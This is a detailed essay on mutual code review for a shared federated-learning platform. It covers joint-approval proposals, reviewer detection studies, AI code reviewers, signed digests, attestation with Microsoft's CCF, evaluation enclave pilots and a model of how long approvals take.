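A shared training platform can use a simpler arrangement. If the partners can't agree, they can stop training, which wastes reserved machine time but leaves each of them free to use its own data and models. An expiry date for each version would still be useful because it would make the partners reconsider an old version instead of keeping it out of habit. The date should fall between training runs so that no version expires during one.

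Partners may also want an emergency power, and a draft treaty shows one way to limit it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let the head of a technical body change certain limits on AI development immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China, the initial members of the governing council, both approved it. Thirty days would be far too long to leave unreviewed code on a training platform, because a leak could be complete within hours. An emergency power to stop training would be much safer than one to install new code.

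### Proposals for joint approval of training runs

Other proposals would require joint approval to train a model at all. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests modifying AI chips so that they start work only when all designated parties have cryptographically signed the task. Those parties could include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The paper compares this with nuclear weapon locks that only several authorised people together can open. It calls the idea speculative and possibly justified only in extreme cases.

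The signatories need to know what they are approving, but the developer may want to keep the details secret. The paper suggests that cryptographic proofs might establish particular facts about a training run without revealing anything else, but that this needs more research. Partners in mutual review have an easier task because they can read the platform's code without seeing each other's data.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses the term "shared model governance" for arrangements in which nobody can train or use a model unless every party agrees. The parties might each hold part of the model, compute on encrypted data, or rely on trusted hardware. The paper describes the hardware approach as hypothetical and calls for demonstrations of all three approaches. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart think trusted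 hardware could let two countries test a model using only code that both had approved. They expect basic versions of this soon but doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

Joint cryptographic control of training runs had not reached the prototype stage by April 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives it the lowest of four feasibility ratings. The open questions include how to choose the signatories and what to do when one doesn't respond. Ten companies can settle both questions in a contract, but rival states would find that much harder.

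The draft treaty relies on inspectors instead of cryptography. A training run of more than 10²² arithmetic operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, and either could refuse. The developer would have to disclose all the training code beforehand and give the technical body supervised access to the data. This too is only a proposal, and the draft acknowledges that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

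Under the treaty, the technical body would approve in advance a set of small modifications that the developer could make during a run, and the developer would report each one when making it. Partners on a training platform could use the same approach on a much smaller scale. For predictable problems such as memory shortages, they could agree before the run which settings engineers may adjust and by how much.

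## What reviewers catch and how much each extra partner adds

An approval rule can ensure that three partners look at a change, but whether any of them notices a problem depends on what they look for, what they know, and how much each relies on the others to be careful.

### What a security reviewer checks

Suppose training keeps failing because one company's updates don't always reach the server. An engineer submits 40 lines of code that save each update to disk and resend it if the first attempt fails. Tests show that the repair works, so a reviewer who cares only about that will approve it, but a security reviewer will have more questions.

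The reviewer checks where data can leave the company. The new code writes an error message after every failed attempt. If the message includes the update and the platform collects error messages centrally, an unmasked copy leaves the company. The reviewer also checks who gains access. Anyone who can open the folder of saved updates can now read them, and that may include a maintenance account that previously had no access to confidential data.

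Secure aggregation must still hide each partner's update when the program retries a send. Sending an identical message twice is harmless, but if the program trains again before the second attempt and reuses the old masks, the server can work out how much the update changed. In the earlier example, the first partner's masks came to −47, so it sent 5 − 47 = −42. If its new update is 6, it sends 6 − 47 = −41, and the server learns that the update rose by exactly 1.

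If the engineer used an outside package to handle the retries, the reviewer needs to know who maintains it and which other packages it brings in. The change should also do only what its description says. If a change described as a retry opens a connection to a new address, the author should explain why or submit that part separately. Mixed changes are harder to review. *SeRe* (2026), which presents a dataset of security-related reviews, cites a study of Chromium OS that warned about both tangled changes and tired reviewers.

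### How often one reviewer finds a flaw

Reviewers seldom raise security unless someone asks them to. *SeRe* cites another study, which found that only 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned security. That figure alone doesn't show how many security flaws the reviewers missed, since most changes probably contain none.

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues directly measured how often reviewers miss security flaws. They planted two flaws in 160 lines of Java code for registering website users. One wrote the user's unencrypted password and email address to a log if a database error occurred. The other was the use of MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly, to protect passwords.

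The 150 participants reviewed the code online, and 71% had at least three years' professional experience. One group received no instructions about security. The other three groups were told that the researchers were interested in security problems, and two of these also got a checklist based on a 78-item list from OWASP, a software-security foundation.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
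|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 items chosen to fit the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction multiplied the odds of detection by eight, which the paper's summary misreports as making detection eight times as probable. The chance of finding MD5 roughly tripled. The chance of finding the logged password rose about fifteenfold, but only one person without the instruction had found it.

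Neither checklist made a significant difference, even though every item on the short one was relevant. A list of questions about masks might help more, because fewer developers know what can go wrong with them, but that is a guess.

The instruction directed participants' attention but didn't give them knowledge they lacked. Those who looked for security problems and still missed MD5 mostly said they hadn't known enough, whereas those who missed the logged password mostly said they had overlooked it. In an earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues describe, many developers who had missed a common flaw found it once they heard it was there, but another 60 still couldn't.

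The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, and about two-thirds of the people who opened the experiment didn't finish it. Engineers guarding their employer's data would probably try harder. Even so, more than half of the participants who were looking for security problems missed a password being logged in plain text.

Reviewing a whole application is no easier. In 2013 Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and experience didn't reliably predict who did well (Thompson, 2017, *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*). Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones (correlation 0.39). Partners should therefore be wary of rating a reviewer highly for never raising a false alarm, because that reviewer may be reporting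 very little.

### The arithmetic of adding reviewers

If each reviewer independently finds a flaw with probability p, then n reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3, at least one of three reviewers finds the flaw about 66% of the time, and at least one of ten finds it about 97% of the time.

Now suppose that 30% of flaws are invisible to everyone, perhaps because no reviewer knows the relevant attack. If each reviewer still finds 30% of all flaws, each must find 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 43% of the visible ones. Three reviewers then find 0.7 × (1 − 0.57³) = 57% of all flaws. Ten find almost 70%, which is the most that any number of reviewers can find.

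| Reviewers | Flaws found if misses are independent | Flaws found if 30% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% |
| 3 | 66% | 57% |
| 6 | 88% | 68% |
| 10 | 97% | 70% |

Going from six reviewers to ten adds nine percentage points in the independent case and only two in the other. A partner can't tell which case it is in by measuring how well one reviewer does, because the figure for one reviewer is 30% in both columns.

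Telling reviewers what to look for may help more than adding reviewers. At the rates that Braz and colleagues found, about four independent uninstructed reviewers would match one instructed reviewer on MD5. For the logged password, it would take about twenty, although that number is very rough because only one participant found the flaw unprompted.

Finding a flaw also doesn't help if the change goes live anyway. Suppose ten partners review a flawed change without talking to each other, and each has a 30% chance of seeing the flaw and refusing, and otherwise approves. At least one partner will see the flaw 97% of the time. But if any three approvals are enough, blocking the change takes at least eight refusals, which has about a one in 600 chance of happening. Extra reviewers therefore add almost nothing under k-of-n approval unless they share what they find. A written objection from any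 partner should pause the change until the others have read and answered it.

### Why reviewers miss the same flaws

In 2014, Meneely and colleagues tested the old open-source slogan that many eyes make all bugs shallow. They compared source files in one release of Chromium that later needed a security fix with files that didn't. Thompson reports that the vulnerable files had more reviewers, which might mean that each reviewer left the work to the others, or equally that developers send dangerous code to more people. The vulnerable files also had fewer participants with security experience, which is harder to attribute to developers seeking more review for dangerous code.

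Thompson found no similar pattern across 2,881 software projects hosted on GitHub. The typical number of people commenting on a change was not significantly related to the number of security bugs, but every ten additional unreviewed changes were associated with 1.7% more security bugs. The bug counts came from a machine-learning model whose estimates of the share of security bugs were off by four percentage points on average, a large error when that share is small.

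Neither analysis is an experiment that varied the number of reviewers. Together they give some support for reviewing changes at all, but little evidence that a fourth or fifth reviewer makes code safer.

One reason may be that reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of flaws. *SeRe* cites research in which reviewers often flagged timing and memory errors but often missed cross-site scripting and SQL injection, which let attackers insert malicious commands into a website or its database. Developers who learned from similar courses and guides will tend to miss similar flaws. If they also run the same scanning tool, the tool will miss the same flaws for all of them. Combining several tools helps, but in one study cited in *SeRe*, 76% of the resulting warnings were irrelevant.

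Trust in other reviewers can make a review worse. One participant who missed the use of MD5 told Braz and colleagues that they would expect "some separate security assessment". In MELLODDY, that expectation would have been wrong for a late change, because no outside auditor saw it before it went live.

The effect can cancel out the benefit of extra reviewers. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 30% of flaws, but each of three finds only 20% because they expect the others to be thorough. Together they find 49%, slightly less than two diligent reviewers would. If the individual rate falls to 10%, the three find 27%, less than a single diligent reviewer would.

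Developers at Meta can send a change to a whole team instead of a person, and everyone on the team may assume that somebody else will deal with it. Researchers there tested a remedy by automatically adding one named reviewer to such changes in an experiment with about 12,500 developers. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports that review time fell by 11.6%, while reviewers spent about as long looking at each change as before. The experiment didn't measure whether they caught more flaws.

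*The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) found that when more people were invited, more failed to respond, and suggests that they may have been relying on each other. But more invitations would lead to more non-responses even if each person were just as likely to respond.

Partners can make it harder for reviewers to rely on one another by naming a person at each company to record what they checked before seeing anyone else's comments.

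### What makes partners differ usefully

In the example with invisible flaws, going from three reviewers to ten adds 13 percentage points. Adding one cryptographer who could see half of the flaws that nobody else can see would add 15. The most useful extra reviewer is therefore somebody who knows what the existing ones don't. For a training platform, that might be an expert in secure aggregation, an engineer who runs large clusters, or a chemist who knows what an update could reveal.

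Reviewers from different employers can also bring different knowledge. The one participant who found the logged password without prompting worked at a bank that warned its staff about that mistake. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that reviewers from ten companies with different histories of security incidents might notice more than ten reviewers from the same company.

Experience building similar software may help too. Thompson describes a programming contest in which teams that had built good programs were better at finding security bugs in other teams' work. Drug companies may therefore do better to send engineers who have worked on distributed training than staff who mainly handle security policy.

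Partners could ask every reviewer to look for security problems in general and give each one an area to examine more closely, such as the masks, the dependencies or the access rights. If each partner checked only its own area, each area would have just one expert reviewer. At the 46% detection rate for the logged password, a single instructed reviewer would miss a flaw more than half the time, whereas at least one of three independent reviewers would find it 84% of the time.

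### Bigger changes from AI

AI coding tools have given human reviewers much more to read. At Meta, the amount of code in each change a person put into the codebase rose by 106% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, according to Houck (2026), *What are code reviews even for?* Together, these increases roughly tripled the amount of code per developer. AI agents, which can carry out whole programming tasks, accounted for more than 80% of the growth.

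Reviewers may also understand AI-written code less well than human-written code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in showing that review is under strain.

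*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of the changes AI agents submitted to popular GitHub projects had either no recorded review or reviews only from AI agents. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

Using AI for review hasn't clearly helped reviewers keep up. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and interviewed 24. Those who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and teams with the longest queues may be the most eager to try AI. Respondents also described authors who didn't take responsibility for code their tools had written. The strategies they found most useful included moving work from the reviewer back to the author.

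A shared training platform could require the author to explain every part of a change before asking three other companies to read it. MELLODDY's late review depended on small, comprehensible changes, and AI tools make it very easy to write large changes that are hard to understand.

### How much AI reviewers find

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 real changes that had each introduced a known defect into an open-source Python project. The best systems identified the defect about 33% of the time. They did better on serious defects. GPT-5.2, when it criticised and revised its own review, found 46% of the high-severity defects and 27% of the medium-severity ones.

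All 174 changes had gone into the projects, so any people who reviewed them had missed the defects or let them through, which makes a third quite a good result. The models may have had help, because the later repairs are public and could have been in their training data. The researchers had also removed defects that another AI model judged impossible to detect from the code alone. But the models they tested were weaker than the best available when the paper appeared, so the result is a poor guide to what AI reviewers can do now.

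In the same test, Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8% of the known defects, so partners shouldn't choose a tool by how sensible its comments look. Pereira and colleagues advise testing an AI reviewer on known defects before using it, and letting it assist human reviewers but not approve changes.

Most of the defects were ordinary logic errors, and security flaws may be different. Thompson notes that the Chromium files with the most ordinary bugs weren't the ones with the most vulnerabilities.

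AI reviewers may still be valuable because their reviews often focus on different aspects of the code than human reviews do, as *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports. In the projects that *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined, developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions, a significantly lower share than for human reviewers. A low adoption rate is not a serious drawback for security, because one correct warning can justify many rejected ones, as long as reviewers still read them.

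### Whether partners with the same model are still independent

Three partners that all follow the same AI model's answer amount to a single reviewer. If that model finds a third of flaws, the partners together also find only a third, whereas three models that each find a third and miss flaws independently would together find about 70%.

The result is much better if the partners' engineers also read the change themselves. Three engineers who each independently find 30% of flaws would together find 66%, and adding the shared model's findings would raise this to 77% if the model's misses are unrelated to theirs. The model can therefore improve or weaken mutual review, depending on whether people use it in addition to their own reading or instead of it.

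Models bought from three suppliers wouldn't be fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, today's best models share more errors than the models tested.

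Partners need to know how often one model catches what another misses, which is not quite the same as how often models agree on a wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports figures for this, though on legal questions rather than code. The best single model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% correctly, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, but the gap suggests that different models have different knowledge and that voting loses much of it.

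*Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports similar evidence for code. Each model found some vulnerabilities that others missed, and so did versions of one model from different stages of its training.

Partners should therefore pool the warnings from different models and have a person check each one. This is more practical for code than for many legal questions, because an engineer can often confirm a flaw once someone points it out.

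Two partners that use the same model can still reasonably count as separate reviewers if their engineers read the change and write down their findings before opening the model's report.

### How far the evidence applies to review between organisations

These studies concern volunteers, single companies or public software projects, and none measures how well competing organisations review a platform that holds their secrets.

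The findings about attention probably carry over, since an engineer at a drug company reads code in much the same way as anyone else. Reviewers at a partner would probably also need a reminder to look for security problems, and would struggle to follow a change spread over dozens of files. The detection rates are much less transferable, because they come from flaws in small web applications and Python libraries, and a mistake in secure aggregation could be far harder to recognise.

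Partners' reviewers may catch more flaws than the reviewers in these studies because a missed flaw could expose their own employer's data. They may also be less inclined to approve a change as a favour to a colleague. But they often review code that another organisation's engineers wrote and that they rarely work on. And a small company may defer to the security team of a much larger one, so reviewers would again be relying on each other.

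The experiments also used ordinary mistakes. Partners should expect to catch fewer deliberately hidden flaws than the figures suggest.

Partners could get better figures by testing themselves. An organiser could plant known flaws in a copy of the platform that holds no real data, and count how many each partner finds. Partners can also use real reviews to estimate how many flaws they miss, if they record their findings separately. Suppose one partner finds ten flaws in a version of the platform, another finds eight in the same version, and four are the same. The first partner found half of the flaws the second found, so it may have found about half of all the flaws. That would make 20 in total, of which the two partners have found 14 and missed six. If they tend to miss the same flaws, the true number of missed flaws is higher.

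## Making sure that only approved code runs

Suppose the engineer in the earlier example corrects the 40-line change that resends lost updates, and reviewers from three partners approve the new version. On a platform like MELLODDY's, several parties still have to handle the approved code before it runs near any data, and somebody could alter or replace it at any step.

### One change, from approval to running program

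The partners first have to agree on the exact version to approve. A name such as "latest" isn't enough, because it can refer to different code tomorrow. Flower's *Sign Hub Apps* describes a tool that lets a reviewer sign either a numbered version of an application or the newest one. If three reviewers sign the newest version on different days, and the author publishes updates in between, three versions may end up with one signature each. Edits after approval are a more obvious danger, so any edit should cancel the approvals, as a new upload does at OpenStack.

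The approved version of the code includes the outside packages it uses. OpenMined's *Data Owner*, a guide for organisations that let researchers train on their data, recommends checking that a project depends only on trusted libraries, such as torch. This check isn't enough without the fixed package versions and digests recommended earlier.

Each reviewer then computes the digest of the fixed version. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3, so even a one-letter edit is obvious. The digest has to cover everything that affects how the program behaves, including the package list, the build instructions and the settings. Old methods such as MD5 are unsafe because an attacker can prepare two files with the same digest, show reviewers the harmless one and install the other. Reviewers should also compute the digest from their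 own copy of the code, since a digest from the author may belong to different code.

The reviewers sign the digest, and the platform counts the valid signatures, much as FlexHEG's chips would before accepting new firmware. Keeping each key on a separate hardware device makes the key hard to steal, but a hacked laptop could still send the device the wrong digest to sign. If a key is stolen, the partners have to work out which signatures are genuine. Flower's tool helps by signing the time along with the digest, but a thief could enter an earlier time unless the receiving server checks it.

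Python training code runs more or less as the programmer wrote it, but the libraries it depends on usually have to be built. A hacked build server could add a few instructions to the program without invalidating any signature on the source code. If the build is reproducible, the partners can detect this by building the program separately and comparing digests. But many builds aren't reproducible, often for minor reasons such as a tool that writes the current time into the file. Honest builds then produce different digests, and staff learn to ignore mismatches. Until the engineers fix this, the partners could build the program once, on a machine that several of them supervise, and sign the digest of the result, though everyone would then depend on that machine. Even a reproducible build won't reveal a tampered compiler if all the partners use it, because they will all get the same bad program.

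Each time a program is about to start, the machine compares the program's digest with the one the partners signed, and refuses to run it if they differ. Checking only at installation would miss later edits. Signatures on old versions remain valid, so an administrator could still reinstall and run a version that the partners have since found to leak data. To prevent this, machines also need an up-to-date list of withdrawn versions.

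Anyone with full control of an ordinary machine can switch off the check that blocks unapproved code, and many platforms keep an emergency account with that level of control. The partners can limit this account to stopping programs. If it must also be able to install code, using it should immediately alert all the partners and cut the machine off from their data until they have reviewed the code.

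Finally, the machine logs which digest it ran, when, and whose signatures it relied on. Every partner should receive a copy immediately, because an administrator who bypasses the check could also edit a log kept in one place. The log can't stop unapproved code from running, but it may let the partners detect it.

### Checks at each partner's own site

A partner can most easily enforce approval on its own machines, where it doesn't need anyone else's cooperation.

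Cremonesi and colleagues describe the digest check in Fed-BioMed, their software for hospitals, as an extra layer of protection and "not a definitive fail-safe measure" against malicious users. The digest covers the code but not the arguments, the values a researcher supplies when starting a run. Cremonesi and colleagues separated arguments from code because waiting for every hospital to approve minor changes could cause "insufferable delays". For example, if approved code uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the researcher could change the dropout rate without asking again.

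Letting researchers set the dropout rate is harmless, but letting them set other arguments could be dangerous. If an argument sets how many patients' records go into each update, a researcher could set it to one, and the update would reveal far more about that patient. Reviewers should consider the worst value each argument could take. Hospitals can also override some training settings themselves.

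Three French cancer centres tried the approval feature in a real deployment, training a model over 40 rounds to outline the prostate on MRI scans. The test showed that separate hospitals could use the feature, but it didn't put any confidential records at risk because the centres used public images, partly to avoid a long ethics process.

OpenFL is another federated-learning package with a history in medical research. OpenFL's *Run the Federation* describes two optional reviews of each experiment. The manager of the central server can review it first, and a rejection ends the experiment before the sites receive any code. Each site that has turned on the option can then review it too. If one site refuses, its software sends the central server a request to stop combining updates, which ends the experiment for everybody. OpenFL is a poor choice for a new platform, however. In November 2025,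 Flower's *Changelog* (2025) announced a guide to help OpenFL's users move to Flower "as the project approaches archival".

Flower Hub, which distributes federated-learning applications, added signing as a preview feature in May 2026. The signing tool downloads an application and unpacks it for the reviewer to inspect. The reviewer then types SIGN and supplies a private key. Flower says a site's software will block any application not signed by the reviewers on that site's list.

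Flower doesn't appear to support k-of-n approval. According to Flower's error help page *SUPERNODE_INVALID_TRUSTED_ENTITIES*, a site's list contains reviewers' public keys and their identification numbers, with no field for a minimum number of signatures. A site that wanted to require three could write its own program to count the signatures that Flower Hub publishes. Alternatively, the partners could set up a joint service that signs an application once three of them have approved it, and every site could trust only that service's key. However, a thief would then need to steal only one key instead of three.

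A site can also turn off the check by restarting the software without the list. The other partners would probably not notice, so a contract that requires every site to use the check should also give them a way to confirm that each site is using it.

The federated-learning system vantage6 offers a store for algorithms. The *Overview* in its documentation doesn't cover review rules and refers administrators to a separate guide for the store. Partners considering vantage6 should confirm that the store can require reviewers from several organisations, not just several reviewers.

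OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, describes a procedure in its guide for data owners that also restricts code after approval. The code runs in an isolated environment, where it can read the private data but can't alter them, and the data owner can stop it at any time. These restrictions would limit the damage from some mistakes that a reviewer missed. They wouldn't stop code from hiding patient data in a model update, because updates have to leave the site for training to work.

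None of these checks tells a partner what the central server is running.

### Code that AI agents write for each site

AI agents can write new code for every study, which makes it harder to track which code people have approved. In November 2026, *FedReady* described an NVIDIA system in which agents prepare data and code for federated learning. An agent on the central server proposes a common data format and the training code. Agents at each site write programs that convert local records to that format.

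The agents can't approve their own work. The surrounding software tests each piece of code and ties the result to the code's digest. The training code, for instance, must first complete a trial run on synthetic data. If an agent repairs a program, the repaired version counts as a new attempt, and the earlier result doesn't apply to it. Each site checks the digests again before training, and the agents have no further role once the inputs are fixed.

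This is a sound way to connect tests to the code that runs, but tests are a weak substitute for reviewers. In the part of the study that used clinical tables, agents wrote some of the tests as well as the code, so the same misunderstanding could affect both. In one group of patients, a 1 in the outcome column meant death from colorectal cancer. If an agent took it to mean death from any cause, its program could pass its test even though both were wrong.

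NVIDIA's researchers ran the whole study on one computer, used public datasets to represent private sites, and skipped human approval. *FedReady* states that real use would require an operator's approval and stronger confinement of the code. It also assumes that the computer running the checks can be trusted.

The agents that write the code also need scrutiny. They ran on an AI provider's servers, so when an agent read local files, excerpts from records could reach that provider. Partners who approve only the finished code would miss this leak, because it would happen while the agent was writing the code.

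### Enforcement for the whole group

Partners who want to control the central server together can make its access to data depend on their votes. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes Microsoft software of the same name, usually shortened to CCF, that runs a shared service for a group of organisations. The service's code runs in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that isolate a program and its data from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's administrator can't read or change them.

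A new version goes into service in the following steps.

1. A member proposes the version's code ID, which identifies the exact program.
2. The other members vote, and each signs its vote. If enough approve, CCF adds the code ID to a list of trusted versions.
3. An operator starts a machine with the new version. The machine's hardware produces an attestation of the code in its enclave, and CCF compares this with the list.
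4. The members vote on whether to admit that machine.

The existing machines give a new one the keys to the service's private data only after verifying its attestation. An administrator who installs altered code therefore gets a machine that can't decrypt the data. This is a much stronger safeguard than an ordinary digest check, which the same administrator could switch off.

By default, CCF requires a strict majority, so a group of ten needs six votes. Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* gives an example with three members, in which the first votes yes, the second votes no, and the proposal takes effect as soon as the third votes yes. Each vote is a short program, and a member can write one that approves a proposal only if it matches, item by item, the one the member reviewed.

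A member may belong to several groups that use CCF, so Microsoft also provides a check that ties a proposal to one service. Partners on a training platform could similarly tie their approval of a debugging version to a test system with synthetic data. Otherwise, an administrator might reuse that approval to install the debugging version on the real platform.

The group's rules, which CCF calls its constitution, are written as a program. Microsoft's *Governance* describes a sample version that gives every member a veto. The group can also set different thresholds for different actions, so it could adopt tiers like those suggested earlier for a platform with ten partners. Under the default rules, though, the majority that can approve new code can also rewrite the constitution, so the partners would have to set a higher threshold for constitutional changes.

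By default, approving a new version adds its code ID to the list and leaves the old one there, so members should remove the old ID once they no longer need that version. Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations* recommends replacing machines one at a time, so both versions run side by side for a while. A training platform would probably have to pause during such a switch if the new version changed how the partners agree on their masks.

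Members also need to know how much of the program the code ID covers. In CCF, part of the service can be written in JavaScript, which the group changes through a separate type of proposal. These changes also need a vote, but a partner who looked only at code IDs would miss them.

### What outside operators can and can't do

The organisation that runs the machines doesn't have to be a member of the group. This operator can start a new service and hand it to the members, who decide when to open it. It can also propose extra machines and restart the service from its records after a serious failure. According to Microsoft, the operator can't add or remove members or users, and can't update the code, even to fix a security flaw. This arrangement would suit MELLODDY's technical partners, who maintained the central systems but had no confidential data at stake.

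The restrictions slow repairs. If a machine fails at the weekend, the operator can prepare a replacement but has to wait for the members to vote it in. The operator can still shut the service down, but Howard and colleagues assume that it won't do so deliberately.

CCF can instead make the operator a member with the power to approve new code alone. This helps with urgent repairs, but it undermines the group's other rules. Even if the constitution forbids the operator to add members, for example, the operator could install a version that ignores the constitution. Microsoft acknowledges this weakness. Mutual review then depends on the operator's good behaviour.

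A group can also expose its data without running any unapproved code. So that the service can recover from a disaster, CCF splits the key that protects its records into shares, one for each member who takes part in recovery. Any k shares can rebuild the key. Unless the group chooses another number, k starts as the number of these members, but the group can later vote to lower it, even to one. If k is three, three members who obtain a copy of the encrypted records could presumably combine their shares and read everything on their own computer. Lowering k makes recovery easier when a member loses its key, but it also makes collusion easier, so this recovery threshold deserves as much attention as the approval threshold.

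Microsoft built CCF for services such as ledgers and databases, not for training large models. Partners could still use it to hold votes and store keys for a training platform. The training machines would receive the keys to the partners' data only after attestation showed that they were running an approved version of the code. Combining CCF with a training platform would take engineering work, and the training machines would need hardware that supports attestation.

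### Two pilots in which both sides approved the code

OpenMined has tested joint approval on AI models, but only for evaluation, not training. Evaluation raises a similar problem of trust, because the developer doesn't want to hand over its model and the evaluator doesn't want the developer to see the test questions.

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report a 2024 pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Each organisation uploaded its confidential material to a server it controlled, along with an invented substitute in the same format. A researcher used the substitutes to write the evaluation code, then submitted it with rules on how it could use the real material. Both organisations reviewed and signed all the code that would run in the enclave, and could check the enclave's attestation for themselves. The model and the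 test data moved into the enclave only after that. The enclave sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The pilot used no real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Preparing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, including only 1 minute and 11 seconds of computer time. The pilot left the model's architecture visible to the other side, which a company with a secret design might not accept.

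A later pilot used confidential material. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They used unpublished questions from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, and from the Singapore institute. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers. OpenMined's software again handled the approval of each party's code before it ran. But OpenMined describes some of that code as confidential and doesn't explain in the announcement how much of it the other side could read before approving it.

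The pilots suggest that organisations with conflicting interests can agree on code before it can access either side's secrets. Training would be harder than evaluation, which can finish in one short session and return a few scores. A training run may last for days on many machines, and each partner receives a model that could contain traces of the others' data. Trask and colleagues list large clusters of enclaves as future work, partly because the timing of messages between processors might reveal secrets.

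### Checking from outside that the rule is enforced

A written approval rule and signatures don't prove that the machines run only approved code. An outsider, such as a hospital deciding whether to join a platform, could ask to run the following checks, using a test copy of the platform for those that involve altered programs.

- Choose a running machine, obtain the digest of its program, and find valid signatures for that digest from enough different organisations.
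- Build the program from the approved source code and compare the digests.
- Change one character in an approved program and try to start it.
- Try to start a program with one signature too few, then one with enough signatures but two from the same organisation.
- Try to reinstall a version that the partners have withdrawn.
- Change a sensitive setting without approval and see whether the program still starts.
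- Identify everyone who can edit the approval rule, replace a reviewer's key, or turn the checks off.
- Compare two partners' copies of the log. Every program that ran should have an approval, and every use of the emergency account should have an explanation.

If a platform fails one of the trials with an altered program, its approval rule depends on people choosing to follow it. CCF makes part of this inspection easier because it records proposals and votes unencrypted, so an auditor can read them without access to members' private data.

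Attestation is a more reliable way to answer the first item on the list than relying on an administrator, but it also requires trust. Howard and colleagues assume that the hardware and its manufacturer are trustworthy. Trask and colleagues note that researchers have broken earlier enclaves, for example by disturbing the processor while it ran or by inferring secrets from its behaviour.

Even a perfect attestation identifies the code without showing that it is safe. Howard and colleagues assume that the program inside the enclave is correct. If three drug companies had approved the hypothetical repair that skipped MELLODDY's masks, every machine could have correctly attested that it was running the approved version while the server received each company's updates unprotected.

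## How long approval takes and how to shorten it

Nobody appears to have published a measured delay for mutual review of a shared training platform, and the accounts of MELLODDY don't give one. Partners therefore have to estimate the wait from a simple model and from review times in other software projects.

### Where the time goes

Reading the code is only part of the delay. Somebody has to find reviewers who understand it, the reviewers have to make time to read it, the author may have to revise the change, and every site then has to install the result.

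*Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) splits the delay into stages for about 350,000 reviews. In OpenStack's reviews from 2013 to 2015, the median wait was about 4 hours for a first response, 53 hours for acceptance and 62 hours for the merge into the shared code. A quick first response is therefore a poor guide to when a change will be approved.

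Blender, FreeBSD, LLVM and Mozilla lost further time after accepting a change because somebody had to start the merge by hand. This delay typically took 29% to 63% of the total time, depending on the project, and reviewers used it to request further changes in only about 2% of cases. Starting the merge automatically would save a lot of time with little downside.

Partners may also need time to work out what an approval would allow. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, by a designer at OpenMined, describes interviews, workshops and pilot discussions on jointly governed AI evaluations. The main difficulties there came from governance work and unclear policies, even when the technology worked.

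### A model of the wait

Suppose the platform asks ten partners at once to review a change, and all of them eventually approve it. Their response times, including reading time, are independent and average five working days. The times follow an exponential distribution, so a partner who hasn't answered yet is equally likely to answer tomorrow no matter how long the request has been waiting.

If each of ten partners takes five days on average to respond, the first approval takes 5/10 of a day on average. Nine partners remain, so the second takes another 5/9 of a day and the third another 5/8, for a total of about 1.7 days. In general, if the average response time is m, the expected wait for k approvals from n partners is m × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)).

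| Approvals required | Expected wait (working days) | Chance of finishing within five working days |
|---|---|---|
| Any three of ten | 1.7 | 99% |
| Any six of ten | 4.2 | 71% |
| All ten | 14.6 | 1% |
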